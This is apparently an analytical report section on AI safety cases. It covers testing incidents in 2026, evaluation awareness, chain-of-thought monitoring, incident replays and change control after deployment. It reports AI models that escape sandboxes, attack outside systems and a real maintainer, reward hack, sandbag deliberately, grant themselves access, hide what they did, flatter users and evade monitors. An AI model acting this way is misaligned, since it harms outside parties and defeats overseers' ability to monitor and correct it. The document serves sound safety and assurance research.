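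The structure of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* may help to explain this. In its section on misaligned models, the claims about preventing catastrophic harm refer to internal usage and external usage. Monitoring and sandboxing during training and evaluations are covered in an appendix on internal usage. A test that runs on a partner's computers doesn't fit well under either heading, because the model is neither working for the company's staff nor serving a customer behind the usual filters.

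A whole-life case includes testing, but it covers only the hazards its authors list. The diagram by Feakins and colleagues has two hazards, and an agent that breaks into a company while trying to pass a test fits neither well. The damage in these incidents also fell far short of the catastrophic impact in their top-level claim. Someone who used that diagram as a template could have overlooked the same risk that Anthropic did.

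A dedicated argument for testing would probably have worked better at Anthropic and AISI, because it would have raised specific questions that one reviewer could answer. Anthropic's prompts assumed that there was no internet access, but nobody had made sure that Irregular's environment guaranteed this. A contract between the two organisations would have shown that the guarantee was missing. At AISI, the argument's author would have had to defend open internet access, and could have done so convincingly for earlier models. The argument would have helped in July only if it had also set a limit, such as a capability level above which someone had to review it again.

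OpenAI's incident is harder to fit into this view. The company's testing argument could have cited a sandbox it had tested and validated, and a reviewer might reasonably have accepted that argument. The evidence against it came from training. Agents had already got online from the same research environment in May, and the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion had trained while the unauthorised message board and internet access existed. The people leading the response in early July didn't understand why the message board mattered. A testing argument would therefore have needed to state the assumption that no model in training had got past these controls, and someone on the training side would have needed a duty to report the first time one did.

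In a whole-life case, hazard owners could supply this link. The owner of the hazard "an agent attacks outside systems" could list the controls for training, testing, internal use and public use side by side. At OpenAI, the list would have shown chain-of-thought monitoring for many training runs and most internal coding, but none for the ExploitGym tests. A reviewer who saw only the testing argument might not have known that such monitors existed. The best arrangement is probably a separate argument for each activity, with hazard owners who can see all of them, though no company has reported trying this.

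A developer's safety case also can't easily cover what happens at a government institute or a testing company. AISI, for example, decides how to run its tests, and Anthropic can only set conditions for access to its models. An outside tester therefore needs its own safety argument, even if the developer keeps one safety case for the whole lifecycle. The developer can cite the tester's guarantees, but someone at the tester has to be responsible for them.

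Outside reviewers can also miss the connection between training and testing. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI set the period for the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the training runs in May. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the dates of its four incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

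Anthropic is also starting to place outside evaluators inside the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can follow models during training. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic reports that a team from METR has begun to receive such access. An evaluator in that position could compare the training team's records with what the testers assume. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so a company that relies on them to check the links between phases should specify in writing which training and testing records they can read.

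## Whether evidence from training and testing holds in use

Training and testing also produce most of the evidence for arguments about later phases. In 2026, Anthropic and AISI published detailed accounts of evidence that became unreliable between training and testing or between testing and use.

### Flaws in training

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding too many caveats. Both are signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments, which are the practice tasks and scoring rules the model learns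 from.

If the company had kept those three days, the test results could have been misleading too. An alignment test also has a grader, and a model that has learned to please graders by adding caveats may score well on an honesty test without being more honest, and the testers would see only the score.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored those only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic says some flawed environments still get through. The company's risk report on Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, so it can't reflect the full results of the freeze. An argument about training may therefore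 need correcting after other people have started to rely on it.

To find out how much damage such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic later tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack, apparently the same model, in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. A normal training run contains a much smaller share of bad environments, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in released models. But it gives testers a reason to ask which environments the training team found faulty, and when.

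Tests can also miss the effect of a deliberate training decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained in environments such as ones that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible. The second was not, and it was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable.

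After the summer's incidents, Anthropic concluded that leaving out those environments had been a mistake and had probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. It compared the released model with a checkpoint trained on more such environments, scoring both for biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the checkpoint about 2.8. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents. A testing argument that listed the change in training as something to check might have led someone to test for it.

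### When the scoring system can read the reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Mythos Preview, discloses a technical error that gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

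Suppose a model writes "I'll fake this test result" and then fakes it. If the scoring system can read that sentence, it may give the attempt a low score. The model can avoid low scores later by no longer faking results, or by faking them without writing about it. Both changes earn the same reward, so training may produce either. Harmless-looking reasoning is then weaker evidence of harmless behaviour, because it may accompany bad behaviour too.

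Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a model's runs involve sabotage and that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 90% of those runs. About 1 in 1,000 of the runs that the monitor passes then involve sabotage. If training has taught the model not to mention sabotage in its chain of thought, so that the monitor catches only 30%, the figure rises to about 7 in 1,000. The company can't discover the change by reading more of the same transcripts, because the sentences that would reveal it are missing.

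The harm extends to any argument that uses the chain of thought as evidence, including arguments that monitors will catch sabotage or that a model isn't holding back in capability tests. It also affects many measurements of whether a model knows it is being tested. In the earlier example, model M's training team guaranteed that no reward had depended on the chain of thought, but Anthropic could not have guaranteed this for Mythos Preview.

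Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, so it relies on a weaker claim, that the model can't do much complicated step-by-step thinking without writing it down. One piece of evidence is that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording. Another comes from SHADE-Arena, a test where the model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which is still low but a change for the worse.

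UK AISI found a larger change in a test where the model takes over work from an earlier agent that had already begun to sabotage research. When the earlier reasoning mentioned sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know the cause. The training error probably isn't the whole explanation, because it also affected the two older models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

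### Why a good test result may not carry over

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If those runs are a fair sample of real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000, because the upper limit after n independent runs with no failures is roughly 3 divided by n. Distribution shift and evaluation awareness undermine this reasoning in different ways.

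Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people test a model and those in which they use it. If 1% of M's real use is of a kind no tester tried, the 3,000 runs provide no information about that 1%. In the worst case, M does harm every time such a situation arises, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Testers can reduce the problem by covering more situations, but only those they can think of. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within its scope. Its models then faced something like this in tests that ran for 10 to 34 hours.

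Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose M behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90% of the 3,000 runs. Only the other 300 runs show what it does when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that condition is about 1%, ten times higher than if all 3,000 counted. If M always recognises the tests, they set no upper limit, however many runs the testers add. Evaluation awareness can also affect every test in the safety case, which makes it a shared cause of failure of the kind discussed earlier.

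A test can also overestimate the risk. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, points out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A model can suspect that its surroundings are artificial without suspecting that anyone is checking its behaviour, and this distinction matters when interpreting any result. Such reasoning isn't confined to tests, since models in the summer's incidents mistook parts of the real world for a simulation.

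### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), leading models did better than chance, but the best of them still scored below a simple human baseline.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tries to separate clues in the setting that a model is being tested from clues in the task itself. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and ran it on summaries of tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 couldn't reliably tell the results from records of the real work, so the setting was convincing. But when the tasks came from alignment tests, the models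 could still distinguish the tests from real work if asked. A task that offers a model the chance to sabotage safety research may look like a test in any setting.

Newer results depend heavily on how researchers measure awareness. AISI's investigation of its July incident included 100 simulated hacking exercises. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted a thought that the model hadn't had during the exercise, but the gap shows that a model's failure to mention a test in its chain of thought is poor evidence that it couldn't recognise the test. Anthropic's newer models showed much more awareness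 than Mythos 5.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reacted differently to the same exercises, correctly stating in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some of their other experiments because they couldn't be confident about what its behaviour meant. Similarly, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model talked so often about being tested.

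A developer can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for how often the model mentioned being tested. The rates were similar in safety tests and ordinary use, except in a jailbreak test. The report also warns that a lack of such statements isn't evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

Other researchers change a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this in tests for scheming by editing the model's chain of thought. Adding statements that this was a test reduced covert actions, and removing such statements could increase them. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects when they made such changes in open-weight reasoning models.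 It also cites evidence that models may act more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even when they never mention being tested, and deleting sentences from their reasoning wouldn't remove that knowledge.

Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity. In one experiment, they trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code only when it was being evaluated. Steering its internal activity towards "deployment" made it add them less often. Anthropic similarly suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview during its alignment tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is mildly reassuring about deception, but Anthropic acknowledges it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose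 a model that behaved well only in tests.

### Replays of the summer's incidents

The incidents gave researchers long records of models behaving badly outside any alignment test. In a replay, researchers cut one of these records at a chosen point, edit what the model has seen and let the model continue from there, while another AI model simulates the outside world's responses. By changing one thing at a time, they can see what the behaviour depended on.

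Anthropic replayed the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to this plan. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. Adding a line that explicitly said the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. A test with a short task and a recent instruction would therefore have made Mythos 5 look more obedient than it was in a long run.

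Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. So the model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while working on the task.

In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported the results of AISI's own inquiry into the attack on an open-source maintainer. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI edited that summary to add facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even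 after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

A model's answers to questions may be poor evidence of what it will do in use, which is a serious problem for any safety case that relies on them. A testing team could ask a model whether it would attack a stranger's computer, get the right answer a thousand times, and still learn little about what it would do during a ten-hour task in which such an attack looks like the only way to finish.

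Both organisations also ran simulations from the beginning. Anthropic used 150 runs of impossible or misconfigured hacking exercises and counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. It separately tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox during ordinary programming and data work. The AISI figures cover attempts to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

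| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: attempted sandbox escape | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not reported | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 7% |
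| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Mythos 5 does worst in both hacking tests, so its ranking as the worst model seems fairly secure. The size of the risk is less certain, because one test gives a rate of 33% for Mythos 5.1 and the other gives 0.3%. Some of the difference comes from what each team counted. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour, so it expects its rates to be higher than a fixed test would produce. A safety case that used either number directly in its risk budget could be wrong by a factor of 100.

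The newer Claude models may have improved because they are better aligned or because they are better at recognising alignment tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. In Anthropic's hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. AISI recommends that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not. AISI's approach seems safer for a safety case, since the developer carries the burden of proof.

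A rate of zero can also have different causes. When GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 could go through with more attacks if it had better tools or an easier target, so the testing team should record why a model held back as well as how often.

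Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since made its replay scenarios a standard part of testing before release, and it plans to add runs of thousands of turns and tests with several agents. These changes cover the failures it now knows about. It says that designing tests that give a representative picture of behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

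### What surfaced only in internal use

Mythos Preview had already shown the limits of pre-release tests. Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely as an agent, but in early internal use it did things that Anthropic found more concerning than anything in its test suite. When a difficult task was blocked, early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish it, such as giving themselves more access than they should have had. In one case, the model used low-level access to running programs to search for users' login details. In rare cases, it seemed to cover up what it had done.

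Anthropic says it did not know the level of risk when it first allowed internal use. It had seen loosely similar reward hacking during training but couldn't tell what that would lead to in real work. It later added environments that penalised the behaviour, without copying the situations in which staff had seen it. All the severe incidents of this kind involved versions that predated some of its most effective training changes.

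Simulated environments can have flaws that a model can spot, and real use avoids this problem. Real use also includes long, messy tasks on live systems, which are hard to fit into a 24-hour review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that control should depend less on testing before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

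However, evidence from internal use is only as reliable as the monitoring. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both, but the second stage, which chooses about 30 summaries a week for a researcher to read, selected neither. An outside red-teamer from METR also found a strategy that the monitors almost never caught, although the models didn't seem to have any information about it.

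An AI company's staff are also unusual users. They mostly give the model coding and research work, and few of them try to make it misbehave. Anthropic tested its audit on a model it had deliberately trained to introduce bugs only after working across several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed the problem. Ordinary internal use wouldn't have revealed it either, because nobody was using memory files that way, though a new tool could have quickly changed that. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Its three earlier exercises of this kind had all succeeded, so the audit isn't useless, but a safety case should report the failure along with the successes.

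Internal use also exposes the company to the risk it is trying to measure. If the argument for release depends on what staff find during internal use, the company first needs an argument that any problems they find won't be disastrous, supported by limits on what the model can access and a way to undo its actions.

### What a writer can do

The most direct way to make a test's setting realistic is to build the test from real use. AISI has done this with its own coding tasks, and Anthropic now lets its automated auditor give a model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's code and records of actual sessions. A developer could sample such tasks from each group of users the release will reach, with their permission. A realistic setting won't hide a test's purpose if the task itself reveals it. AISI found no sabotage by the three models it tested, but notes that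 a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success.

Developers also have to keep some tests from the training team. Anthropic reserves its audits and monitors for a final check. When one of them finds a problem, researchers build a simple separate test that recreates it, try fixes against that test, and make the new training data different from both the test and the original check. If developers trained a model on the audit itself, the model could learn to pass it without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The replay scenarios will lose value in the same way if developers keep adjusting models until they pass.

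A staged release can produce evidence that tests can't, as long as the company sets the conditions for each stage in advance. The company might extend access from a few teams to all staff only after a stated number of monitored hours, and pause the release if the model tries to bypass an access control even once. Each stage should include some of the uses that the next will bring, because a month of coding by employees is weak evidence of how the model will behave when members of the public ask it for medical advice.

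The remaining uncertainty belongs in the wording of the claims. These examples are for model M:

| Evidence | Too strong | Defensible |
|---|---|---|
| No harm in 3,000 simulated runs | M causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 real uses | M causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of these kinds, unless it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| M rarely mentions being tested | M didn't recognise the tests | M mentions testing no more often in these tests than in real use |
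| M does better than an older model in replays | Training fixed the problem | M acts badly less often in these scenarios, because of better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both |
| Two months of internal use without a serious incident | M is safe for the public | The monitors found no serious incident in the kinds of work that staff gave M |

The weaker claims are harder to use because none of them is enough to support a claim about public use. The release author needs further support, such as safeguards that work even if M behaves worse than it did in testing. But a reviewer can at least see the missing step and ask who is responsible for it.

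### When low ability limits the risk

One reply is that imperfect evidence can still show that the risk from a model that isn't very capable is limited. A model with harmful aims could pass its tests only if it could recognise them as tests, hide its reasoning and choose when to act. A model that does these things badly would probably reveal its aims at some point, so a lack of warning signs is some evidence that its aims aren't harmful.

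Anthropic makes this argument for Mythos Preview, based partly on the low success rate on SHADE-Arena. In another test, an automated investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, and none of the recent models could reliably keep it secret. Anthropic also tested whether models could take an action very rarely and at a chosen rate, which would help them avoid detection. None could do so under realistic conditions.

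Anthropic adds a calculation about repeated opportunities. Suppose a model has n chances to attack and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and it is then:

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

For 100 opportunities this is about 37%, and it barely changes for larger numbers. So even a model that chose the best possible rate would have at least a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking more than once. Repeated attacks give monitors more than one chance to notice, which helps if the company can reverse the damage, but not if the first attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, so it doesn't apply to a model that could recognise one ideal opportunity and wait for it. Anthropic therefore needs the separate evidence that Mythos Preview can't do this reliably.

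That evidence also comes from tests, which a model could in principle fail on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for Mythos Preview, partly because the model would have had to fake a believable level of progress over its predecessors without writing down a plan. But in one transcript from a test of its research ability, the model deliberately chose a worse-scoring submission to look less suspicious. The result would have been more convincing if Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to keep secrets as well as it could.

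A model that is bad at hiding its actions can still cause harm openly. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude caused harm while pursuing its assigned task in places where nobody was watching closely enough, and it never tried to conceal what it had done. To limit that risk, a developer needs evidence that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage, or that containment and live monitoring would stop it.

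The argument from low ability is therefore strongest for specific harms that need skills the model clearly lacks, such as an advanced cyberattack. It is weaker for hidden aims, and it holds only until models become capable enough. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview already gives less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than usual. An author who uses this argument should state the test result that would invalidate it, such as a 10% success rate on SHADE-Arena, and name who must rewrite the case when a new model reaches that result.

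## When the developer changes the model after testing it

The evidence in a safety case applies to the version of the model that was tested, but developers rarely go long without changing a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within about a year of launching it, all under the same name. A safety case therefore needs rules for deciding which changes require a new review of its argument.

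### What different changes affect

| Change | Part of the safety case it touches | How a failure could show |
|---|---|---|
| Further training after the tested checkpoint | The context of every test result, and any assumption that the model gains no dangerous ability | The released model completes a task that the tested checkpoint failed |
| An update after release | The same claims, plus evidence from earlier use, such as incident rates | Complaints within days, or a slow rise in a failure that nobody measures |
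| A new system prompt | Claims about how the model behaves | The model loses a habit that the old prompt produced, such as asking before it deletes files |
| New tools or memory | Claims about what the model can do, and the list of hazards | The model completes long tasks it used to fail, or causes harm that builds up over several sessions |
| Compressed weights | The assumption that tests of the full-size model still count | Average scores hardly move, but the model refuses fewer unusual requests |
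| Weaker safeguards | Control arguments and estimates of misuse | Red-teamers need less time to get a harmful answer |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* says that refreshing the data or combining models can also invalidate earlier evidence, and that users' working habits can change the risks.

After testing a model, a developer may compress it by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. This change is easy to overlook because the team making it may regard it as an engineering matter, but customers then use a different file from the one the testers had. Developers often have respectable reasons for weakening safeguards too. If a filter blocks chemistry students' homework, the product team may make it less sensitive. If the filter then misses 3 in 100 dangerous requests instead of 1 in 100, the developer has to account for the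 increase in the release argument.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

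The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal for reinforcement learning based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

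The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

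The user trial was badly suited to finding sycophancy because it mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and a sycophantic model is good at producing answers that people like. The new reward signal had the same weakness, so the faults in training and testing had a common cause.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has concluded that no launch is "small", and now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions.

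### Deciding whether to reopen the argument

Engineers use change-impact analysis to trace what a change does to a safety case. Kelly and McDermid divide it into five steps. Suppose a product team wants to give model M a web browser:

1. Someone recognises that the browser may challenge the safety case.
2. They find the entry it contradicts, here a note that M had no internet access in its tests.
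3. They follow the links in the diagram. A change of context may affect every claim beneath it, and each affected claim may weaken those above.
4. They choose a repair, such as repeating the cyberattack tests with a browser or limiting M to approved sites.
5. They rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, and check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else.

Step 3 is meant to mark too many claims, and an engineer then decides which of them the browser really affects. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason whenever the engineer decides a claim is unaffected. These records deserve a reviewer's attention, because a claim wrongly judged unaffected won't get any new tests.

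Recognising a change can be harder than tracing its effects through the safety case. Kelly and McDermid describe how British train drivers who hear a warning buzzer too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. A safety case that assumes drivers respond to the buzzer is then wrong, although nobody has altered the train. Staff who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time could fall into the same habit. Tracing also covers only the links that somebody has drawn in the diagram. If a safety case for GPT-4o had contained no claim about sycophancy, tracing the new reward signal wouldn't have revealed the problem.

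Leaving a margin and using different kinds of evidence can make a safety argument more tolerant of change. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the software gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. When engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still support the claim, and a corrected figure of 2.9 seconds would still be well within the limit.

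No company can repeat the full analysis for every altered line of a system prompt, so the safety case should state in advance what triggers a review. One trigger is a gain in ability, such as a rise in M's score on a quick set of tasks by more than an agreed amount. Another is elapsed time, because users find better prompts and tools even when the model stays the same. An incident, such as an attempt to bypass an access control, can also trigger a review. The GPT-4o update suggests that developers should also count the changes since the last full test, because changes that are harmless individually may cause harm together.

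After a trigger, testers need to test all the changes together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a pattern for the argument, in which the top-level claim is that system X "remains acceptably safe after update U". The pattern supports this claim with a formal change procedure, a comparison showing no statistically significant decline, live measurements within limits set beforehand, and a record of who approved the update.

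A developer who compares each update only with the previous version may miss a gradual rise in failures. If each of 20 updates raises a failure rate by 5%, each increase may be too small to detect, but the final rate is more than two and a half times the original. Developers should therefore also compare each update with the last version that had a full safety review.

If a problem appears after an update, the company should be able to return to a version whose safety argument still holds. A safety case that relies on rollback has to allow time both to notice the problem and to reverse the change. For GPT-4o, this took about five days from the start of the rollout. The old version may also need new tests if the tools or safeguards around it have changed. An emergency fix is also a change to the tested system. OpenAI's new system prompt went live on the same day that staff recognised the problem,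 so they can't have had much time to test it.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators can avoid reviewing every update to a device. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without seeking approval again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI and recommends that a plan include three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

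In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test with pass criteria set beforehand. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on new data from the same kind of patients, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The plan can't change the device's intended use. It must also state whether people or software will carry out the updates, how often, and whether every device will get the same update.

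If a retrained model misses its pass criteria, the manufacturer has departed from the plan. The manufacturer will probably need a new application before releasing a significant change outside the plan. If it goes ahead without one, the FDA can seize devices or go to court. Changes to the plan itself generally need approval too.

The rules also limit gradual decline. A manufacturer can get some devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

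A plan like this might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have listed retraining on fresher data and user feedback as planned changes, with its existing tests as the pass criteria, and the results would have looked good. Advance approval works only if the tests cover whatever the change might damage. Achieving that coverage is easier for software that reads one kind of scan than for a chatbot people consult about almost anything.

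Developers of general-purpose models could still use change plans for narrower changes. A plan might allow the developer to compress the weights if the smaller model matches the original on a fixed set of tests, or to retrain a filter every week if its miss rate stays below a limit. The plan could exclude new tools and new reward signals, whose effects are harder to predict. The developer would then reserve full reviews for the changes most likely to need them.

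### Claims tied to live measurements

A change plan covers changes the developer intends to make. Dynamic safety cases are also updated in response to what happens in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed them using an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts them with the traditional view that an argument that needs updating once the system is in operation was invalid to begin with.

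Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* explains the 2015 proposal, in which engineers identify the main uncertainties in the argument, monitor data about them, analyse how the data affect confidence in each claim, and respond. Some responses follow rules written in advance. If an argument assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density and traffic exceeds it, software can remove the part of the argument that depends on the assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software can assign an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence.

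*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reports that Cârlan and colleagues extended the idea to frontier AI in December 2024. They proposed a management system that links a safety case's claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and revises the case semi-automatically as the AI system changes. They demonstrated it on a safety case template about cyberattacks.

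In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) give a numerical example of an indicator, which has a quantity to measure, a threshold, and a period or number of operations over which to count. In the example, an aircraft taxis along a runway by itself while a neural network estimates its position from optical sensors. A backup system should disconnect the network when its estimates go wrong, and it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). Denney and Pai set the threshold at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

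Operators then allow the aircraft to stray further before the backup acts, to get more aircraft through. By the original definition, the backup fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. Including the earlier tests, it has succeeded in 30 of 42, or about 71%. The new data also suggest that something obscures the runway markings more often than expected. With both updates, the estimated chance of an aircraft leaving the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations, an increase of 49%.

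The risk is still in the same official category, so the change might be acceptable. But if operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, roughly 15 times the original and above the approved level. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety "practical drift". It can happen without an accident to warn anyone, and each step may have a sensible reason. They insist on counting failures by the original definition, because the indicator would never show the drift if operators redefined a failure whenever they relaxed a safeguard.

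Ten operations are too few for a reliable alarm, however. If the backup still worked 75% of the time, chance would produce more than 2 failures in 10 operations about 47% of the time. An AI company can often collect more data. In the earlier example, model M's testing argument guaranteed that a monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts. The company could plant 200 attempts a week, expect the monitor to miss about 10, and reopen the claim if it misses more than 16. With these invented numbers, chance would cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If an update doubled the miss rate to 10%, the indicator would detect the change in the first week about 79% of the time.

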